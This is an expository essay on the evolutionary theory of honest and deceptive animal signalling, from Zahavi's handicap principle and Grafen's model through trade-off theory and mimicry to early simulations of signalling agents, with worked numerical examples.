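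The bluffing model predicts that predators should chase stotting gazelles often and catch them just often enough to break even, which is 30% of the time in this herd, compared with 60% for gazelles that don't stot. Caro's cheetahs don't fit this prediction. They often gave up when a gazelle stotted, and nobody had seen one catch a stotting gazelle. Their behaviour is better explained if stotting shows that the gazelle has seen the cheetah, or if slow gazelles cannot fake it. Testing the prediction in wild dogs would require counts of how often they chase stotting gazelles and how often those chases succeed.

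## Free, faked and partly honest signals, 1991 to 2014

Stotting can be an honest signal even if it costs fast gazelles nothing, as long as it costs slow ones more than they would gain by bluffing. Suppose stotting costs a fast gazelle nothing and a slow one a fixed 0.7 of a life, but deterring a chase would gain the slow one only 0.6. Only the fast gazelles stot, so no gazelle incurs the cost and predators can trust the signal.

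A slow gazelle in this herd would lose 0.7 by stotting, so the cost of faking is 0.7. The equilibrium cost, which honest senders bear once the system is stable, is zero. Trust in this herd therefore depends only on the cost of faking, whereas Zahavi had attributed trust to the burden that honest animals carry.

### A cost that nobody pays

Theorists separated the two costs in stages. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) credit Hurd (1995) and Számadó (1999) with showing that honest signals can be almost free when senders have only a few signals to choose from. Most theorists still thought that continuously varying signals, like those in Grafen's model, had to be costly. Lachmann and colleagues showed that these can be almost free too.

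Their simplest example is a signal that costs nothing up to the sender's true quality but kills any sender that goes higher. All senders then signal their true quality and pay nothing. Real costs are unlikely to jump like this, but a smooth curve can have nearly the same effect. For example, suppose that claiming a quality of s is worth s to the sender, and that the claim costs a sender of true quality q

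w × e^((s − q)/w)

An honest sender claims s = q and bears a cost of w, because e^0 is 1. At that point the cost is rising as fast as the benefit, so the sender would lose by claiming either more or less. The cost of honesty is 0.5 when w is 0.5 and only 0.01 when w is 0.01, but in the second case a sender that exaggerated by 0.05 would bear a cost of about 1.5. The steep rise in cost just above the truth deters exaggeration.

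This is compatible with Grafen's proof, which requires extra advertising to cost something but doesn't determine the total. The males in his example gave up most of their chance of survival because he assumed this chance was q^a. Lachmann and colleagues kept his benefits but changed the shape of the cost, and found an honest equilibrium in which signals cost less than 0.01.

They did not conclude that most real signals are free. A peacock's body limits how the cost of a tail can vary with his quality, so honest peacocks probably do bear a cost. If a chick's begging attracts predators, the danger may be the same whether or not the chick is hungry, in which case honest chicks face it too.

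The distinction changes what field biologists should measure. Stotting could be honest even if it takes a strong gazelle almost no energy, as long as it is dangerous for weak gazelles. To find out, researchers would have to make weak gazelles stot more than they normally do. The theory also becomes harder to test, because a low cost to honest animals no longer counts against it.

### Rivals that punish bluffers

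Receivers can also punish faking. The standard example, though biologists dispute it, is the male house sparrow's black bib. A larger bib indicates a better fighter and takes few resources to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength.

Hurd (1997), in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, modelled two rivals that show their badges at the same time and then decide whether to fight. In the model, half of the animals are strong and half are weak. An honest animal attacks a rival with a matching badge, flees from one with a stronger badge, and gives one with a weaker badge time to leave.

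Suppose the prize is worth 1, a fight between equals costs each animal 0.2, and an attack by a stronger rival costs 0.9.

| A weak animal's badge | Payoff against a strong rival | Payoff against a weak rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0, because it leaves in time | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Strong | −0.9, because the rival attacks | 1, because the rival flees | 0.05 |

Bluffing wins the prize from every weak rival but provokes an attack from every strong one. It isn't worthwhile as long as the attack costs the bluffer more than 0.7, which is half the prize plus the cost of an equal fight. The strong rival attacks because it expects an equal fight, from which it would gain 0.3 on average. It doesn't need to know that the badge is false or want to enforce honesty.

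In this model, making one of the badges slightly costly to display changes nothing, but if the cost is high enough, surprisingly only weak animals will use that badge. Strong animals can win by fighting, so they have less to gain from a badge that prevents a fight. Similarly, fast gazelles have less to gain than slow ones by deterring a chase.

Lachmann and colleagues argue that sparrows can rely on easily produced badges because a rival can check them by approaching or starting a fight. A peahen, by contrast, can't check a male's genetic quality before she mates. They predict free signals where interests coincide or where receivers can check the claim, and costly signals elsewhere.

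However, if sparrows punish dishonest badges but often misread them, honest birds will get into harmful fights, so selection should favour clear signals. Signals that rely on punishment may also last longer. A peacock benefits from any mutation that makes a long tail easier to carry, which could eventually make the tail useless as a signal, but a sparrow cannot evolve a way to make its rivals attack less.

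The same reasoning helps explain how people with conflicting interests can communicate with words, which take almost no effort to say. Lachmann and colleagues imagined a man who asks a relative for one, two or three goats, rabbits or apples. If the effort of saying each word kept him honest, saying "two" would have to take enough effort to stop him asking for two goats when he needs one, but that would be too much effort to ask for two apples. Listeners who punish false claims avoid this problem because they respond to the whole request. A complete theory would also have to explain why listeners bother to punish, which Lachmann and colleagues left to later work.

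### Senders that meet the same receiver again

Receivers can also punish a liar by ignoring it in future. In *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000) used a model to show that low-cost signals can evolve between animals that interact repeatedly, even when their interests conflict.

Suppose a lie gains an animal 0.6 today, but the receiver always finds out and never believes that animal again. Being believed is worth 0.2 to an honest animal at each later meeting. If the chance of another meeting is always d, it can expect d/(1 − d) more of them, so honesty pays when

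0.6 < 0.2 × d/(1 − d)

This requires d to be above 0.75. If receivers sometimes failed to detect lies, the animals would have to meet more often.

Repeated meetings would not keep slow gazelles honest, even if predators remembered individuals. An animal has a reason to protect its reputation if it will sometimes have good news that it wants others to believe. A gazelle that is always slow never has such news. Predators will chase it whenever it is honest, so it loses nothing if they stop believing it.

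### A relative who may need water

The Sir Philip Sidney game is named after an Elizabethan soldier and poet. In the story behind it, as summarised in University of Maryland's *Sir Philip Sydney Game*, a wounded officer must decide whether to give his last water to a wounded soldier who begs for it. Maynard Smith turned this into a model in 1991, with relatives in place of the soldiers. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, use a version in which each player's payoff is its own fitness plus a share of the other's, because relatives carry some of the same genes.

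Let that share be 0.5, as for a parent and child. The donor's own fitness is 1 if it keeps the water and 0.7 if it gives the water away. A relative that gets the water has a fitness of 1. Without the water, a needy relative has a fitness of 0 and one that isn't needy has 0.6. The donor cannot see whether the relative is needy.

| Relative | Own gain from the water | Net gain to the donor from giving | Net gain to the relative from getting it |
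|---|---|---|---|
| Needy | 1 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.20 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85 |
| Not needy | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.10 | 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25 |

The donor and its relative agree that a needy relative should have the water. A relative that isn't needy still wants the water, but the donor would rather keep it. If asking were free, relatives would ask whether or not they were needy.

Suppose asking costs every relative the same amount and the donor gives water only to those who ask. If the cost is between 0.25 and 0.85, relatives will ask only when they are needy. An equal cost can keep this signal honest because the honest senders, who are needy, gain the most from asking. In the gazelle herd, the potential liars have the most to gain, so an equal cost doesn't keep the signal honest.

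A free request can be honest if the donor and the relative have close enough interests. If the water were worth only 0.1 to a relative that wasn't needy, taking it would leave that relative worse off, because the donor's loss counts as a loss of 0.15 to the relative. The relative therefore wouldn't ask, even if asking were free.

Honest asking can leave both sides worse off than no asking at all. If half the relatives were needy, the donor would do best to give to all of them without being asked, and both sides would be better off than with honest asking, even at the lowest cost that keeps it honest. According to Quanta Magazine's *Hunger Game*, Bergstrom and his colleagues drew attention to this problem in 1997, and it is unclear how evolution could lead to signalling that leaves everyone worse off. But if only 20% of relatives are needy and asking costs 0.25, both sides do better with honest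 asking than with no signal.

In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had learning programs play the game and found that in most cases the donor learned to give without a signal. They concluded that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling. But in each test the relative was always needy or never needy, so the donor could not have learned anything new from a signal.

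### Requests that donors sometimes believe

Now suppose asking costs only 0.1 and 20% of relatives are needy. If the donor gave to everyone who asked, relatives that weren't needy would give up 0.1 to gain 0.25, so all of them would ask. The donor would then do best to keep the water, because relatives gain only 0.52 on average, and half of that, 0.26, is less than the 0.3 it costs to give. But if donors never gave, relatives that asked only when needy would waste less than those that always asked.

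A partly honest equilibrium exists between these extremes. Let g be the share of requests that the donor grants. A relative that isn't needy does equally well by asking or staying silent if

0.25 × g = 0.1, which gives g = 0.4

Now let x be the share of those relatives that ask anyway. The donor does equally well by giving or keeping if the relatives that ask gain 0.6 on average, since half of 0.6 equals the cost of giving. Needy relatives gain 1 and the others 0.4, so one in three of those that ask must be needy:

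0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8x) = 1/3, which gives x = 0.5

Of every 100 relatives, all 20 needy ones ask for water, and so do 40 of the others. The donor grants 40% of these requests, so 8 needy relatives and 16 others get water. A request still carries some information, because 33% of those who ask are needy, compared with 20% of all relatives and none of those who stay silent.

| Situation | Donor's average payoff | Relative's average payoff |
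|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks and the donor keeps the water | 1.240 | 0.980 |
| Asking costs 0.1 and is partly honest | 1.210 | 1.028 |
| Asking costs 0.25 and is honest | 1.255 | 1.100 |
| Asking costs 0.85 and is honest | 1.195 | 0.980 |

The donor would be better off if nobody asked, because it does no better by granting a request than by refusing, and half of the fitness its relatives lose by asking counts as its own loss. Predators hunting the herd of bluffing gazelles likewise gained nothing from the information in stotting. A signal can therefore persist even if it doesn't benefit the receiver.

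In 2013, Zollman, Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger proposed this kind of equilibrium as an alternative to the handicap principle. According to Quanta Magazine, they applied it to both costly signals, such as the peacock's tail, and low-cost ones, such as begging. Hungry chicks should always beg, and less hungry ones only sometimes. Parents should sometimes feed a chick that begs and never one that doesn't.

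Johnstone and Grafen (1993), in *Dishonesty and the handicap principle*, had already argued that signals need only be honest on average, and that perfect honesty will almost never occur. Their argument depends on senders using different strategies, so that some cheat while enough others remain honest. Hurd compares the receivers to shopkeepers in a city where 5% of 20-dollar bills are counterfeit. If they treat every bill as worth 19 dollars, they can accept them all without losing money on average. In the model of Zollman and his colleagues, by contrast, receivers have to refuse some requests to limit bluffing.

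### Which outcome evolution reaches

Huttegger and Zollman point out in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that the usual test for stability shows only that rare variants cannot invade a population at an equilibrium, not that a population is likely to evolve to that equilibrium.

Kane and Zollman simulated how populations of senders and donors would evolve. Each sender always asked, never asked, asked only when needy or asked only when not needy. Each donor always gave, never gave, gave only when asked or gave only when not asked. Strategies that did better than average became more common. They drew random values for 1,000 games in which honesty was stable, and started each game from 1,000 random mixes of strategies. In almost half the games, only a tiny share of starting mixes led to honest signalling. Partly honest signalling was much more likely to evolve in a similar set of games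 with less costly signals.

They then gave senders both a costly signal that could support full honesty and a less costly one that could support only partial honesty. In the great majority of games, more starting mixes led to the partly honest equilibrium than to the fully honest one. The reverse held only when the costly signal's cost was near its minimum and the other signal cost almost nothing.

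The water example suggests why a low-cost signal has a better chance. When few donors respond, asking mostly wastes effort. Needy relatives gain by asking only if donors grant more than 12% of requests when asking costs 0.1, 29% when it costs 0.25, and 71% when it costs 0.6. A high-cost signal may therefore disappear before enough donors respond to it. But the cost can also be too low. At 0.01, donors at the partly honest equilibrium would grant only 4% of requests, which is almost the same as ignoring them.

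Wagner's *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* reached a similar conclusion about Spence's model of schooling. Evolving populations were unlikely to reach the equilibrium that fully separates able workers from less able ones, but partly informative mixtures were important.

These results don't show that partly honest signals are more common in nature. Kane and Zollman chose the costs and benefits at random, whereas real ones presumably follow some pattern. Their simulations left out mutation and chance, and treated parents and offspring as separately evolving populations. A given signal also had the same cost for both kinds of sender, which ruled out the free but honest signals that Lachmann and colleagues described. Kane and Zollman acknowledged that they had compared the handicap principle with only one alternative.

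A laboratory experiment with people gives the idea some support. Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2020), in *Communication without common interest*, found that partial communication could still occur when signal costs were too low to align the players' interests. However, *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* points out that the experiment's control condition was a game in which interests were aligned. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the signal's cost made it partly honest.

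The model is harder to test in animals. Hugh Drummond, a biologist who studies blue-footed boobies, told Quanta Magazine that parents sometimes ignore an intensely begging chick for up to 20 minutes and then feed it. The parents could be refusing some requests, as the model predicts, or waiting until the food is digested enough to bring up. Kane and Zollman also warn that a partly honest signal can look like an honest one with random error, so researchers would need statistical tests that distinguish the two.

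### Harmless animals in warning colours

Many poisonous animals have bright patterns that predators learn or evolve to avoid. Scaramangas and Broom (2022) explain in *Aposematic signalling in prey-predator systems* that an honest warning can benefit both predator and prey, because without one, the predator may waste effort and the prey may be injured before the predator detects the poison. But harmless species, called Batesian mimics, can copy the pattern. In Müllerian mimicry, several poisonous species have the same pattern and share the losses while predators learn to avoid it.

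A predator should respect the pattern as long as harmless mimics are rare enough. Let m be the share of mimics among the animals with the pattern. Eating a mimic gains the predator G, and eating a poisonous animal costs it L. Attacking pays on average if

m × G > (1 − m) × L, which means m > L/(G + L)

If a meal benefits a predator by 10 units and a poisoning harms it by 30, the predator should ignore the warning pattern once mimics make up more than 75% of the animals that have it. If a poisoning harms it by only 10, the threshold is 50%.

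Attacking an animal with the pattern may also take time the predator could spend getting other food. If that time would bring in food worth A, the predator should attack only if m is above (L + A)/(G + L). If A is 5 and the loss from poison, L, is 30, the threshold rises from 75% to 87.5%, so other prey help to protect mimics.

Mimics are protected without being poisonous themselves. The warning still works because the poisonous animals that share the pattern are common enough or dangerous enough that predators do better to avoid it. As mimics become more common, predators have more reason to attack animals with the pattern, and each mimic becomes less safe.

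Mimicry of coral snakes fits this reasoning. According to *From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2014), the closest mimics live at the edge of the coral snakes' range, while poorer mimics survive in the centre. Coral snakes are abundant there, so predators do well to avoid anything that looks similar.

Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether predators and mimics could evolve from a population that started with neither. They used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves with random mutations and compete for food. A program had to collect 10 units of food to reproduce. Some prey evolved into predators when a mutation added an instruction to attack. A predator gained a quarter of the food its victim had eaten.

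The researchers made half of all newborn prey poisonous, a quarter harmless and a quarter potential mimics. The poisonous prey's appearance was fixed, so at first it was only a cue. Potential mimics could evolve to change their appearance, and predators could evolve to attack only prey with a particular appearance.

At a poison level of 0.1, a predator that ate poisonous prey lost 10% of its stored food. A predator with 9 units would lose 0.9 units, but would gain 0.25 from eating a young mimic that had eaten 1 unit. By the formula above, it should ignore the warning only if mimics made up more than 78% of the prey that looked poisonous, or 31% if each mimic had eaten 8 units. At a poison level of 0.4, these thresholds would rise to about 94% and 64%. If every potential mimic copied the poisonous prey, a third of newborns that looked poisonous would be harmless. That share is slightly above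 the lower threshold at 0.1 but well below both at 0.4, so predators had a much clearer reason to avoid such prey at the higher poison level.

The populations evolved for about 4,200 generations, with 30 runs at each poison level. Below 0.2, predators rarely evolved to avoid poisonous prey, although avoiding them would apparently have helped. At 0.4 and above, predators evolved to avoid them in every run. Potential mimics showed no clear preference for the poisonous appearance at 0.1 and 0.2, but preferred it at 0.3 and 0.4, where predators were more likely to avoid it.

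Mimics weakened the warning but did not destroy it. When the researchers prevented mimicry, predators evolved to avoid poisonous prey at lower poison levels. In another test, predators saw a mimic's false appearance only 10% of the time and its true class otherwise. At poison levels of 0.3 and above, the share of potential mimics that imitated poisonous prey was 29% to 41% of the share when the disguise always worked. Lehmann and colleagues concluded that even very imperfect mimicry can evolve, though it was much less common in this test.

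The design of the experiment helped the warning survive. The software made half of all newborn prey poisonous, however well the mimics were doing, and capped each class at 1,000 animals. Successful mimics therefore could not multiply to the point of greatly outnumbering the poisonous prey, as a real species might.

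## The dispute over the handicap principle, 2020 to 2026

By 2001 theorists had shown that an honest signal can cost its sender almost nothing, but most textbooks on animal behaviour continued to teach Zahavi's handicap principle. In a review published online in 2019 and in print in 2020, Penn and Számadó argued that the principle is false and that biologists accepted it largely because Grafen had misinterpreted his own model. Számadó and several colleagues have since developed a rival theory based on trade-offs. Other biologists, including Grafen, accept much of the same mathematics but still call it costly signalling theory.

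### The case against Zahavi

Penn and Számadó reject the idea that cost or waste itself makes a signal honest. They find Zahavi's reasoning circular, since he first said that costly ornaments evolve because they are reliable and then that reliable ornaments evolve because they are costly. They also repeat Dawkins's objection that if selection favoured burdens as such, it should have produced males with one leg and one eye.

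Zahavi replied that signals evolve by a special process, "signal selection", which favours waste, whereas ordinary natural selection favours efficiency. He never explained how this process would work, and Penn and Számadó see no need for it. A tail that shortens a peacock's life can still spread, as Darwin had supposed, if it brings him enough extra matings, and in that case the tail isn't wasteful.

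Maynard Smith and Harper had tried to keep a testable version of the handicap principle by separating the cost of producing a noticeable signal from an extra, "strategic" cost that keeps it honest. Penn and Számadó object that nobody has worked out how to measure the strategic cost. If peahens judge a male by how much he has invested in his tail, the whole investment is the signal, and none of it can be counted as extra.

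Zahavi also wrote that a reliable signal costs a cheater more than an honest animal, and that a false signal must cost more than the cheater could gain from it. Penn and Számadó accept this, but assign it to a separate hypothesis they find in his 1977 paper. Readers who take it as his considered view will find much less to reject in his work.

### Efficient males in Grafen's model

Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen's model supports only the 1977 hypothesis. In Grafen's example, a male of quality 0.4 does best to advertise at 3.69. The table shows the two factors that make up his fitness separately.

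| Advertising | Chance of survival | Mating success, compared with 3.69 | Fitness, compared with 3.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 (the minimum) | 16% | 13% | 59% |
| 3.00 | 6.4% | 49% | 92% |
| 3.69 | 3.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 4.50 | 1.6% | 192% | 91% |

Advertising at 3.69 gives the male the best available balance between surviving and mating, so Penn and Számadó call it an efficient investment. Advertising at 4.50 would be wasteful.

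But the advertising is still wasteful in another sense. If females could see his quality directly, he could advertise at the minimum, keep the same mating success and survive 16% of the time, which would make his fitness almost five times as high. Penn and Számadó are right that no male in the model could do better by wasting less, but having to prove his quality still deprives him of most of the fitness he could have had. Spence's abler workers would likewise be better off if employers could see their ability directly.

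### Honesty at any equilibrium cost

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out which costs are compatible with honesty in general. In their model, a sender asks a receiver for an amount z of some resource. The receiver would do best to give an amount ẑ, which depends on the sender's quality, but it cannot see that quality. The sender gets a benefit B(z) from the resource, and a function T(z) covers everything else that asking does to its fitness. In the simpler version of the model, the two add up:

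w = B(z) + T(z)

Honesty is stable if the sender's fitness peaks exactly at ẑ, so that it wants to ask for what the receiver wants to give. At a peak, the slope is zero and the curve bends downwards. Working backwards from these two conditions, Számadó and colleagues found that close to ẑ the function must have the form

T(z) = D − B′ × (z − ẑ) − (½B″ + ε) × (z − ẑ)² + …

B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit at ẑ, and ε is any positive number. The term with B′ cancels the gain from asking for slightly more, and the term with ε makes any departure from ẑ a loss. D is what an honest sender gains or loses from signalling itself, apart from the receiver's response. Neither condition restricts D, which can be negative (a costly signal), zero or positive (a signal that benefits the sender), so infinitely many functions keep the sender honest.

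For example, suppose each unit of the resource is worth 1 to the sender, the receiver would do best to give 2 units, and ε is 1.

| Amount the sender asks for and gets | Fitness if D = −1 | Fitness if D = 0 | Fitness if D = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The sender does best to ask for 2 in every column. Changing D adds the same amount to all three options, so it cannot affect the choice between them.

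When the two parts multiply, as survival and mating success do, equilibrium cost and stability are less clearly separate. According to the abstract, they are independent in both versions, but the results section shows that in the multiplicative version the slope of T has to change in proportion to D. A slight exaggeration must reduce T by the same percentage as it raises B. Honest equilibria with zero or negative cost still exist.

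Számadó and colleagues trace the high costs in Grafen's model to two further assumptions: that the cost of a signal always rises with its intensity, and that the worst sender gives no signal and incurs no cost. Under these assumptions, every better sender must incur some cost. The researchers accept that the assumptions may be realistic for some animals, but they object that Grafen generalised from them when he wrote that a character which signals quality "must be a handicap".

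Under the formula, as Grafen argued, the cost of a slight exaggeration must equal its benefit to the sender. Számadó and colleagues argue that he was wrong to infer from this that honest senders must bear a cost overall.

The result shows that honest signals can be free or beneficial, but not that any animal has such a signal, since the modellers constructed T to make honesty stable. Számadó and colleagues also point out that models of this kind fix how much the sender asks for, but not how intense the visible signal is. As a result, some solutions that count as honest have senders of different quality giving the same visible signal, and a real receiver could not tell those senders apart.

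### An experiment with 196 students

In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Flóra Samu and Károly Takács (2022) tried to test equilibrium cost against trade-offs in the laboratory. They recruited 196 students at Corvinus University of Budapest for 12 sessions between January 2018 and January 2019. Each round, the computer reassigned roles so that half of the participants were senders and half were receivers, and half of the senders were of high quality.

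A sender chose one of two symbols. The researchers classed one as a high signal and the other as a low signal, but participants didn't see these labels. After seeing the chosen symbol, the receiver decided whether to give the sender a resource. Any sender who got the resource earned 1,200 forints. A receiver earned 1,200 forints for giving the resource to a high-quality sender or refusing it to a low-quality one. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and each group played three of the nine possible versions. Participants received 1,000 forints for turning up, plus their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

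The nine versions combined three equilibrium costs with three trade-offs. The equilibrium cost was what a high-quality sender paid for the high signal, which was 100 forints, nothing, or minus 100 (the sender received 100). The trade-off was what a sender lost by choosing the high signal over the low one. It was zero for everyone, 1,500 for everyone, or 200 for high-quality senders and 1,500 for low-quality ones. In the last case, a low-quality sender would lose more by bluffing than the resource was worth.

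The researchers took the handicap principle to predict honesty whenever the equilibrium cost was positive. Later game theory predicts honesty whenever the trade-off is worse for low-quality senders, whatever the equilibrium cost. Under either theory, signals should be honest if both conditions hold and dishonest if neither does.

| Versions of the game | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
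|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium cost of −100 | 59.4% | 54.8% |
| Equilibrium cost of 0 | 57.0% | 52.7% |
| Equilibrium cost of 100 | 60.3% | 51.5% |
| No trade-off | 49.1% | 48.2% |
| Same trade-off for all senders | 55.9% | 51.8% |
| Worse trade-off for low-quality senders | 71.0% | 58.1% |

Guessing would give 50% in either column. The trade-off had a large effect on honesty, but the equilibrium cost had no significant effect. Receivers did better than chance only when the trade-off was worse for low-quality senders, and then only slightly.

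Behaviour was still changing when the games ended. In the last rounds with the unequal trade-off, about 65% of high-quality senders used the high signal, while over 90% of low-quality senders used the low one. A receiver who fully trusted the signals at that point would have been right at least 77% of the time. No version of the game reached full separation. Some students tried to signal honestly even when doing so didn't benefit them, perhaps because they would soon be receivers.

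The experiment is good evidence that unequal trade-offs promote honesty. It is weaker evidence against the handicap principle than it appears, because of the payments used in the three versions with unequal trade-offs.

| Equilibrium cost | High-quality sender, low signal | High-quality sender, high signal | Low-quality sender, low signal | Low-quality sender, high signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | Receives 300 | Receives 100 | 0 | Pays 1,500 |
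| 0 | Receives 200 | 0 | 0 | Pays 1,500 |
| 100 | Receives 100 | Pays 100 | 0 | Pays 1,500 |

A high-quality sender always gives up 200 forints by choosing the high signal, even when that signal is "beneficial". The researchers changed the equilibrium cost by adding the same amount to both of the sender's options, like D in the formula. Spence's theory would also predict that this makes no difference. In one of the versions where the handicap principle supposedly predicts honesty, high-quality senders paid 100 and low-quality senders paid nothing, whichever signal they chose. Such a payment doesn't test anyone's quality, so Zahavi probably would not have expected honesty there.

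### The theory of signalling trade-offs

In *A general signalling theory* (2025), Számadó, Zachar and Penn proposed replacing both the handicap principle and costly signalling theory with what they call signalling trade-off theory. They define a trade-off as a relation between two quantities in which one cannot increase without the other decreasing. Both can be benefits, as with mating and survival. A cost and a benefit don't necessarily form a trade-off, because a change that increases the benefit may also reduce the cost. Számadó and colleagues therefore think that measuring a signal's cost alone can never explain its honesty.

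One proposal is to treat signals like any other trait in life-history theory, the branch of biology that studies how organisms divide their resources between growth, survival and reproduction. Animals in better condition get more in return for the same investment, so their best level of signalling is higher. If each animal signals at the level that is best for itself, its signal reveals its condition. This requires animals to face different trade-offs, because otherwise they would all signal at the same level.

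This approach fits Grafen's warning that males with larger ornaments may survive better because they were better males to begin with. Biologists compare such males to people with big houses, who also tend to have big cars. Any one household that spends more on its house has less left for a car, but rich households can spend more on both.

Számadó and colleagues also use the theory to explain deception. An animal that is about to die has little future to protect, so it may signal as strongly as a healthy one. Biologists call this terminal investment, which many but not all studies support. Harmless butterflies can copy the pattern of toxic ones if the pattern is no harder for them to produce. On this view, dishonest signals should be just as costly as honest ones.

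The abstract describes unequal trade-offs as both necessary and sufficient for honesty when interests conflict. "Sufficient" is too strong, because a slow gazelle in the invented herd can lose more by stotting than a fast one does and still benefit overall. According to the article's own glossary, partly honest equilibria are to be expected when low-quality senders lose too little by faking.

The claim that honest signalling requires unequal trade-offs has a different problem. If senders of different quality each choose the signal that is best for them, and their choices differ, their trade-offs must differ in some way. Finding an unequal trade-off behind an honest signal is therefore weak support for the theory. It would be more informative to test the claims that honest senders often bear no cost and that dishonest signals cost as much as honest ones, because these could more easily turn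 out to be false.

### The defence of costly signalling

Many biologists already used "costly signalling" to mean that faking is costly. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry wrote in 2014 that the potential cost of faking is the fundamental aspect of the theory, and that the theory covers honest signals with little or no cost at equilibrium. Falk and colleagues (2025) still describe any difference in costs or benefits between senders as a "handicap" mechanism, and Számadó and colleagues quote them as an example of the confusion.

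In their 2018 model, Biernaskie and colleagues showed how a single theory can produce both cheap and expensive signals. They extended Grafen's model to a trait that already varied with quality before anyone used it as a signal. Suppose that each male bird has a tail length, n, at which he flies best, and that n is greater for better males. With the model's constants set to 1, a male with a tail of length a that females judge to be of quality p has fitness

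w = e^p × e^(−(a − n)²/2)

Females gain by judging quality correctly, so males come to grow tails longer than n to distinguish themselves from slightly worse males. How much longer depends on how steeply n rises with quality. For males well above the worst, the model gives these results:

| Rise in n per unit of quality | Extra tail length | Fitness an honest male loses by the extra length | Fitness a male one unit worse would lose by copying him |
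|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12% | 86% |

The signal is honest in every row. When n rises steeply, a worse male could copy a better one only by growing a tail far from his own best length, which would ruin him, so better males need little exaggeration to stand out. When n rises slowly, copying is easy and better males have to exaggerate much more. Biernaskie and colleagues conclude that cue-like signals, which take little to produce, and extravagant handicaps lie on one continuum, and that all are honest because faking would harm the signaller too much.

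They explain index signals in the same way. If bluffing harms a weak animal more than it helps, selection will favour bodies in which the signal depends directly on quality, so that weak animals never attempt to bluff. This physical link then keeps the signal honest, and it evolved because bluffing did weak animals more harm than good.

In 2023 Számadó and colleagues agreed that physical constraints are one mechanism of honesty and that signals range from free to very costly. They denied that costly signalling theory gives the evolutionary reason for honesty, and added that the range should extend to negative costs, meaning signals that benefit the sender. The tail model measures costs from the best tail length for flight, so they cannot be negative. Compared with having no tail, however, a slightly exaggerated tail might well be a benefit. Whether it counts as costly depends on the comparison,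 as with the "beneficial" signal in the experiment.

### Words and evidence

Most of the dispute between these two groups is therefore about wording. Both hold that honesty lasts when a sender would lose more by exaggerating than it would gain, and both accept that honest senders may lose almost nothing. In *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Zachar says the real question is what faking the signal would cost a person, including the opportunities given up, and Biernaskie and colleagues could say the same.

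Számadó and colleagues insist that the distinction matters, because the old vocabulary led biologists to spend years measuring the costs to honest animals. That criticism of the research is fair, but changing the name doesn't make the cost of faking easier to measure.

Zahavi's stronger claim, that honest animals must waste something, does make a distinct prediction, but it has fared badly in tests. Számadó and colleagues list studies of peacocks' trains, bowerbirds' bowers, deer antlers and chicks' begging that failed to find the expected costs. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite a finding that peacocks with longer trains take off faster, but by their own comparison with houses and cars, this could happen even if the train slows every peacock.

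### What each side would expect of stotting

Zahavi's stronger claim implies that fast gazelles lose something substantial by stotting, and that predators would stop trusting the signal without that loss. If strong gazelles were found to lose nothing by stotting, and wild dogs still passed them over because they stotted, that would count heavily against him. Finding a substantial loss would not prove him right, because Grafen's assumptions also lead to costly signals, without requiring waste.

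Costly signalling theory, as Biernaskie and colleagues use the term, and trade-off theory would both predict that a slow gazelle made to stot at a predator would lose more than it gained. Making one do so in an experiment would test the idea they share, but would not show which theory was right.

The 2018 model suggests a further test. If fitter gazelles already bounced much more than weaker ones before predators took notice, stotting should only slightly exaggerate the way gazelles bounce when no predator is near. If the original difference was small, the exaggeration should be large. Researchers could compare the same gazelles' leaps in play and in front of wild dogs.

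Trade-off theory also has the awkward implication that the sickest gazelles should stot as much as they can, as a form of terminal investment. A gazelle so sick that any chase would kill it has nothing to lose by leaping. If predators chase only three quarters of the gazelles that stot, as in the bluffing version of the herd, stotting would cut its risk of death from 100% to 75%. FitzGibbon and Fanshawe found less stotting in the dry season, when gazelles were probably in poor condition, which suggests the opposite. But most of those gazelles were presumably far from death, and the sickest may have been too weak to leap. To test the prediction, observers would need to record whether dying gazelles that can still leap do so when wild dogs approach.

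## Honesty and deception in experiments with artificial agents, 1998 to 2026

Researchers who work with artificial agents can set the cost of each signal, record every lie and repeat an encounter thousands of times. Nobody appears to have found a way to control signals this way in gazelles, by changing how one stots without also changing how it runs. The earliest artificial agents started without any language, and their cost-free signals mostly failed when interests conflicted, as the theory predicts. Since 2025 researchers have run similar experiments on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of human text. For these models, a message such as "I will choose A" already has a meaning before the game starts.

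### Simulated animals, robots and learning agents

In *Co-operative and competitive signalling*, a chapter of his 1998 thesis, Noble modelled animals that call when they find food. Half the time there is food, which only the signaller can see. Calling costs the signaller 1, and coming to look costs the receiver 1. If the receiver comes and there is food, each animal gets a payoff, which can be negative because, for example, the signaller may lose by having to share. Honest calling is stable only if each animal's payoff is greater than its cost of 1.

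Noble let populations of 100 simulated animals evolve for 500 generations under 121 combinations of payoffs, with 25 runs of each. Populations that started honest kept communicating only where both sides gained, and those that started silent began to communicate in a smaller range of cases. If the food was worth more than twice the cost of the trip, receivers did well by coming every time, so signallers had no reason to call.

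In a second version, signals could vary in cost, and they became costliest when the signaller gained a lot and the receiver gained only slightly. Noble inferred that chicks should beg more loudly to the male raising them than to their mother in species where he is often not their biological father.

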